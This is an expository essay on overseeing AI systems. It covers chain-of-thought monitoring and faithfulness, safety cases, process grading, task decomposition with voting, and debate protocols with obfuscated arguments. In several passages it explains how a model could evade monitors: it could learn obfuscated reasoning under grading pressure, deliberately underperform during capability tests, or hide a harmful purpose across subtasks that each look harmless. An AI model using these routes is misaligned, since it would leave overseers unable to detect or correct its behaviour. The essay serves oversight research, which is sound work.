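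The monitor had the correct answers, so its perfect score doesn't show that reading the chain of thought helped. All the changed answers were wrong and all the others were right, so the monitor could also have scored 22 out of 22 by ignoring the chain and checking only whether the final answer was correct. The experiment doesn't test the more interesting question of how well a monitor does when nobody knows the answer.

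The researchers also tried to find where in the model the expert's opinion had its effect. They copied internal activity from a run without the claim into a run with it, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer recovered:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the strength of the model's preference for the right option over the expert's. If m is 4 without the claim and −2 with it, and copying some activity from the run without the claim into the run with it raises m to 1, then R is 3/6, so half the preference is recovered. None of seven such tests isolated a compact site that controlled the behaviour. In a selected set of chains, 73% mentioned the expert. A mention shows that the model acknowledged the opinion in writing, but it doesn't show that the opinion affected the answer in the way the chain describes.

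Li and colleagues want researchers to list the links their claims depend on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for undue deference to authority. The university's evidence would support using its monitor to flag answers swayed by authority on similar questions, but not showing students the chain as a record of how the assistant reached its answer. Treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning would fall between these two, because nobody had cut or altered the chains to test whether it was.

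### How much faithfulness a monitor needs

If monitoring required every chain to be a complete and accurate record, the evidence so far would be discouraging. Schulz argues that it doesn't. He is interested in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and proposes one in two parts:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model isn't capable of the dangerous act.
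2. With its chain of thought, the model can't reason its way to the act without a monitor noticing.

If a model needs a dozen dependent steps to copy itself to another server, and can't work through them internally, it has to write some of them down, and a monitor can stop it when it does. This is true even though the chain of thought may also contain irrelevant remarks or a made-up account of how the model did some sum. The model can also do some reasoning without writing it down, as long as that reasoning isn't enough for it to copy itself.

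Schulz relies on a distinction between chains the model needs to get its result, which are part of the computation, and chains it doesn't need, which may be only rationalizations. He accepts that rationalizations are untrustworthy, but cites evidence that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the chain. Korbak is also hopeful because models tend to write out their plans even when they could do otherwise, and often fail when told to keep certain information out of their chains.

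The first part of the argument is hard to establish. To measure what a model can do without its chain, a tester has to stop it from reasoning in writing. Blocking the chain isn't enough, because the model may reason in its reply to the user instead and so look more capable than it is without written reasoning. The tester may also underestimate the model, either because they didn't let it use filler text that would have helped or because it deliberately did badly. Underestimating the model is the dangerous error, because it would make the safety case seem stronger than it is.

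This argument also covers only one act at a time. A model might cause a catastrophe by a route that needs no monitorable reasoning, such as a harm that no step mentions, and Schulz says that each such route needs its own safety case. Still, his argument replaces a vague question about whether chains of thought are faithful with two questions that a developer can test for a given model and danger.

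### Training a model to mark its own reasoning

A developer can also make the chain easier to monitor. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trained two small reasoning models to insert a marker followed by the new answer whenever their working answer changed.

They built the training examples with a method much like Lanham and colleagues' cutting test. They stopped a chain after each step, made the model answer immediately, and inserted that answer into the chain as a marker wherever it differed from the previous answer. Then they trained the model on the marked chains. Performance stayed the same or improved on all three kinds of task they tried. They had first tried to get the model to produce the markers through prompting and reinforcement learning, but both failed.

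The markers let a monitor check a short list of moments instead of thousands of words. In one test, the model had to cross a grid to reach a series of objects while avoiding hazards such as water or lava. A program checked each action the model proposed in its chain. If the final choice was unsafe, the program could fall back on an earlier safe one. This worked for 80% of the chains that would have ended in an unsafe action, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

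The success was due mostly to the program, which distinguished safe moves from unsafe ones almost perfectly. When Cui and colleagues used language models as monitors instead, the models had difficulty identifying unsafe actions. Few real tasks have hazards as easy to define as a lava tile. The general idea may apply to other tasks better than the figures do, because a marked change of answer shows an overseer where to look even when judging the answer takes an expert.

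### Why grading can spoil reading

Rewarding a model for its written reasoning can make that reasoning less useful to someone who reads it for signs of misbehaviour. Let x be the chain, a the answer, r(a) the score for the answer and g(x) a grader's score for the chain. If training uses both, the model's reward is

r(a) + λ · g(x)

where λ sets how much the chain counts. The grader sees only the text. Two models that write the same chain and give the same answer get the same reward, even if one of them followed the chain and the other got there by a route it never mentioned. So when a model writes something the grader dislikes, training can improve its score by changing how it reasons or by changing only what it writes, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

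If the model learns only to write differently, the overseer is worse off than before, because the misbehaviour continues and the evidence for it is gone. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem with answers when training models for approval made people accept more wrong ones. Schulz cites two studies showing that models might learn to obfuscate their chains of thought under realistic circumstances.

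Lightman and colleagues view grading more favourably, arguing that it directly rewards a process people endorse, whereas rewarding outcomes can teach a model to exploit the measure of success. Uesato and colleagues add an argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, an action earns nothing for changing their preferences later, so training doesn't favour the nudge.

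Both sides have a point, and whose point matters more depends on what the grader can verify. In mathematics, a careful grader can check whether a step is correct regardless of how the model actually produced it, so rewarding correct steps mostly produces correct steps. But when the grader is looking for an intention to deceive, the only evidence is what the model wrote, and a model that leaves out any sign of the intention gets the same reward as a model that doesn't have it.

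This suggests grading steps for correctness where somebody can check it, and keeping any search for bad intentions out of the reward. Setting λ to zero removes the direct incentive to look innocent, but it doesn't guarantee a readable chain, because training on answers alone may favour private shorthand if that works better. Cui and colleagues' markers are a mild intervention by this standard, since the training examples recorded whatever answer the model would have given, good or bad, and nobody rewarded it for seeming well behaved.

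A developer who finds something alarming in a chain of thought can stop the action, or find and fix the flaw in the task or reward that encouraged the behaviour. Penalizing the alarming sentence is the easiest response, but also the one most likely to leave the developer without a warning next time. Even without a penalty, a developer who keeps discarding models with alarming chains and retraining until one looks clean is selecting for clean-looking chains, though more slowly.

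## Whether checking the parts amounts to checking the whole

Oversight by decomposition relies on an inference with three premises:

1. The split is sound: correct answers to the subtasks would settle the original task.
2. Every subanswer is correct.
3. The recombination is sound: the final answer follows from the subanswers.

If all three premises are true, the final answer is correct. This inference is valid, but an overseer must rely on judgments that the premises are true. Most objections are about how often those judgments are wrong, or whether anyone can make them at all. A further objection is that a correct answer can still do harm.

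### Errors accumulate

The second premise requires every subanswer to be right, so it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of subtasks grows. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A single chain of thought has the same problem when its answer depends on every step.

The standard reply is to do each step several times and take a vote. With three attempts at a step, the majority is right with probability

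p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.99 this is about 0.9997, and 0.9997¹⁰⁰ is about 97%.

That calculation also assumes independent errors, and the assumption matters much more here. Suppose a model gets 99 of the steps right every time and always makes the same mistake on the remaining one. Its average error rate is still 1%, but every run fails, and taking three votes on the bad step doesn't help because all three repeat the mistake. Reviewers can also all miss the same thing. If three people have read only chapter 3 of the mystery novel, all three will probably agree that the chapter's summary can leave out the sugar.

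Voting on each step also requires the steps to be generated separately. A model writes a chain of thought in one go, so developers usually collect several whole chains and vote on their final answers. Voting on final answers works less well as chains get longer. If each step had a 99% chance of being correct, a chain of 1,000 steps would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts.

### A million moves without a mistake

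Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied splitting and voting as fully as possible to one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

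The researchers used a separate call for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The calls were isolated in the sense used earlier, although each depended on the output of the one before.

For each move, the program kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

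1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 moves, increasing k, the lead in votes required to accept an answer, from two to three raises the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right from about 35% to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes a little more than ten times as many votes.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI. With k set to 3, it completed the puzzle without an error.

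Errors weren't fully independent, even on such uniform steps. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened on many more moves when the program accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number, apparently because both faults were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

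The experiment is good evidence that accumulating errors need not make a long procedure fail. It is much weaker evidence for the other two premises, because the puzzle satisfies them almost automatically. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to split the task, and recombining the answers meant listing the moves in order. Every move also had one right answer, which made votes easy to count. Counting votes would be harder for a task like summarizing a chapter, where two good answers will hardly ever match word for word.

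Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction between having an insight into how to solve a problem and executing a known solution. They have begun testing a version in which models also propose ways to split a task and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps, or can be split only in ways that aren't feasible to discover.

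They also argue that tiny steps are safer. A model call given only one step has little room to do harm, is easier to audit, and can run on a small model that may lack the dangerous abilities of a large one. These arguments are reasonable, but the puzzle experiment didn't test them. No one judged the individual moves during the run, either. The program treated agreement between copies of one model as a sign of correctness, but if the model had a consistent bias, the copies would have agreed on the same mistakes.

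### Right parts, wrong whole

A model can know every fact a question needs and still get the question wrong. Press and colleagues documented this in 2022 in the GPT-3 family of models, with questions about celebrities and general knowledge that required combining two facts, and called it the compositionality gap. In the definition that *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses, it is the proportion of examples in which a model gets both of these right:

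- x → f(x)
- f(x) → g(f(x))

but gets x → g(f(x)) wrong. For example, a model may know that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but fail to name the capital of Hamlet's country.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirmed that the gap between solving the parts and solving the whole persists in newer models, on a larger set of tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 pairs of linked facts. Each model knew at least 19 of the first facts and all 20 of the second, but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that combined them. A typical mistake was to stop at the first fact and answer "Denmark".

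Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews research in which larger models show clearer signs of working out the first fact internally but are hardly better at the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes findings that a model's upper layers often fail to use the intermediate result even when the lower layers have found it.

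Some of the apparent gap may come from unreliable memory. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a model that answers a simple question correctly once may still fail to recall the same fact inside a longer question. It therefore counts only failures that remain after checks on the single facts, and it still finds some.

These studies mostly concern small models that answer without writing out intermediate steps, so they aren't a good measure of what a large reasoning model can do. Writing the intermediate answer, "Denmark", first turns the combined question into two simple ones. In that respect, the gap is an argument for both decomposition and chain-of-thought prompting.

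Confirming that a model knows each fact does not show that it will answer the combined question correctly. An overseer can address this gap by checking, as a separate step, whether the model combines the facts correctly.

It can be hard to check whether true claims support the answer drawn from them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes dishonest debaters who made only true claims but arranged them to suggest something false. Their opponents had to pick one claim to attack, but none was false. To fix this, the researchers added a question to every round, asking which answer the claims best supported. The honest debater could then attack the implication instead of a claim. A chain of thought can mislead in the same way, but its reader sees all the claims together and doesn't have to pick one.

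### Judging one step of an argument

In an experiment it describes as exploratory, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only one step can together tell a true claim from a false one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

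The procedure followed the three-premise inference, and each judge saw one step. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims, and had to say how likely the main claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim passed only if every step did.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

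Those figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose how to combine the judgments after seeing the results. In the version reported above, one very sceptical judge was enough to reject a step. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th-percentile judgment to be above 50%, only 60% of accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49% of claims that were true to begin with. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

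One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seems to support the claim. But the activists were adults, one of them a college graduate, and the reviewer was insulting them. The expert arguing against the claim knew it was false but couldn't show it, because the evidence was scattered through the review and no quotation could be longer than about 200 characters.

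Another argument failed at the recombination step. It claimed that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the reviewer cared about the politics, and the reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the missing step, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because a quotation from the review can't show what an argument has left out.

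True claims had a related difficulty. A review may make a film sound good through a page of sympathetic description in which no sentence praises it, and that is hard to convey in a few quotations.

Ought replied that most of these faults could be remedied, for example by letting the second expert write explanations, training the judges, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but its researchers hadn't tried these remedies. They also couldn't tell whether arguments with subclaims did better than simpler ones with only quotations, so the experiment gives no reason to think that more splitting would help. An overseer reading a single chain of thought about the review would avoid some of these problems, because they could read the whole chain and perhaps the review too.

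### Flaws that nobody can find

In Ought's experiment, somebody usually knew what was wrong with a false claim. Barnes and Christiano found a worse case while running debates between people on physics questions. In these debates, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones, choose one they dispute, and repeat the process until the disputed claim is simple enough for a judge to decide. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge needs to examine only a tiny part of a huge argument, provided the honest debater can steer the debate towards a flaw.

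In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so the argument must contain a mistake. Neither knows where the mistake is, so the honest debater can't point it out.

The simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. There are fast tests that prove such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, picks some number X, and argues as follows:

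- It has no such factor below X.
- It has no such factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. If the debater guesses a range, the opponent splits it in two and repeats the move.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause real trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if it's wrong. The debater then assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all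 are true is less than 1 in 1,000. The debater has then almost certainly assumed something false, but doesn't know which subclaims are false.

A judge can't simply distrust long, intricate arguments, because honest arguments on these questions were long and intricate too, and a single error could invalidate them. Whether an argument is honest or dishonest, nearly every step that the judge checks is correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 50 at random will find the flaw only 5% of the time.

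Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checking would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Besides debate, the problem affects iterated amplification and anyone who grades a long chain of thought line by line, since a model can write a chain with a mistake that neither it nor the grader can locate.

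### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing the rules of debate so that the honest side only has to be suitably unsure about where the flaw is, rather than having to find it.

One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round, and in the last round a person judges the claim directly.

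Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, the bet gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it's false. Over many such bets the prover breaks even:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

A prover that hides the flaw from everyone, including itself, has nothing to bet on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can in general leave the prover in this position, on average over questions, using computation comparable to the prover's.

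An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, meaning one in which small errors in the subanswers can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

In their example, two-thirds of published studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. Overturning the claim would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be flawed, which gives ρ = 4. To deny the claim, an estimator must assign a large chance of error to many good studies, and the prover can profit by betting against those estimates.

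In a 100-step proof, by contrast, one bad step ruins the whole proof, so ρ = 100. The estimator can reject a correct proof outright while giving every step a 99% chance of being right. Each estimate is then off by only one percentage point, so the prover has very little to win.

The result also depends on these conditions:

- The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly.
- Each claim must split into only a few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.
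- The person's judgments in the last round must be right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasize that stability is necessary for the method to be useful, but not for it to be safe. If the only available argument for a true claim is fragile, the prover loses and the claim is rejected. That is the better way to fail, but it means that the method sets aside the long honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wanted to rescue. (The definition of stability has already needed one repair. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original version.)

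*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question, not just on average. The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses immediately, or pick a subclaim at random and continue from there. The probabilities for the random pick are calculated from the structure of the argument.

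Suppose a prover claims that two-thirds of papers support a conclusion when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers on the prover's list must then be bad, so checking ten of them at random would catch the lie about 94% of the time, however many papers there are. The protocol rules out arguments in which a single bad paper would change the result, such as a claim that only 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find the bad one.

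The saving is larger when the argument has several levels. If each claim has 99 subclaims and there are three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 subclaims. If ρ = 4 at every level, the overseer needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain they want to be.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. The exclusion of fragile arguments therefore extends beyond these two designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another possible way around it for mathematics, in which a computer checks formal proofs and debate is kept for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

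All of this is theory so far. Both papers describe what debaters would do if training found the best strategies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave later experiments to test whether language models can learn those strategies. It's also unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. A scientific consensus often has one, but a decision about whether a new aircraft is safe may not, since one overlooked fault could make it crash.

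### Knowledge that resists splitting

An overseer may also face good answers that nobody can break into checkable parts. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably 90% confident in a conclusion without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts can make an argument short, but the expert may trust those concepts from long experience rather than proof. For example, an experienced editor may know that a chapter comes too early in a book long before working out why.

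Ought recognized the difficulty in its work on factored cognition, using a reader halfway through a maths textbook as its hard case. It argued that a network of small questions and answers can carry out any algorithm, so if the network fails on a problem, it is because people working in short sessions couldn't come up with the right steps, not because those steps are impossible to run. Ought suggested starting with the textbook's language, turning each proposition into an explicit structure that later workers could look up and compare.

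Ought acknowledged that earlier AI researchers had tried to write down knowledge in roughly this way and failed. It hoped to do better because its method could use extremely inefficient procedures. A model would be trained to predict their results, so nobody would run them in full. But a model trained this way gives answers without steps, as in iterated amplification.

Requiring explicit steps can make a system worse at its job. Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about four points on short factual questions, and the loss could be greater for work that depends on taste. Commenters on Lanham's proposal worried about this loss of capability, since many decisions are easier to make than to justify. A chain of thought has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the model can write down some of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

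The reply in that discussion was that people already do much valuable work in explicit steps. Mathematicians publish proofs, programmers write code that others review, and remote workers pass most of their work to each other in writing. An AI that controls a fusion reactor might perform much worse if it had to explain every adjustment in English, but an AI that writes software would lose much less performance.

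An overseer can check a proof line by line without knowing how anyone thought of it, even though the key idea may have come from a mathematician's years of accumulated intuition. Checking the parts is less reliable for work whose quality isn't visible in the finished steps. Reviewers can confirm that each function in a program does what it should and still disagree about whether the design will cause trouble in two years.

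### Harm that appears in no step

All the objections so far concern whether the final answer is correct. Wentworth's objection to Lanham's proposal, that an AI can do enormous damage without ever reasoning about it, applies even when every answer is right. If the task is to design a cheap fusion power generator, the subquestions may cover everything the design needs and all be answered correctly. The generator would then work, but it could still do harm that nobody had asked about.

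Lanham replied that her proposal targets only reasoning people would disapprove of, which leaves such side effects to other methods. Wentworth expected that adding a subtask to check whether the plan would kill people would catch that one harm but not the countless others that nobody would think to list. He argued that asking the AI which questions to ask doesn't solve the problem either, because it amounts to asking the AI what people should want, and an overseer can rely on the answer only if the AI is already trustworthy.

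Another participant suggested having several models, trained or prompted differently, search each plan for harmful effects and write out all their reasoning. The models might miss the same things, but they would at least be assigned to look for harmful effects, which the model that made the plan was not. This seems worth doing, although, like any check of how a task was split, it can't prove that no question is missing.

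Whoever divides up a task can also hide a harmful purpose by choosing parts that each look harmless. An overseer who reads a single chain of thought at least has the whole plan in one place, but one who reviews an isolated subtask may not know what the plan is for.
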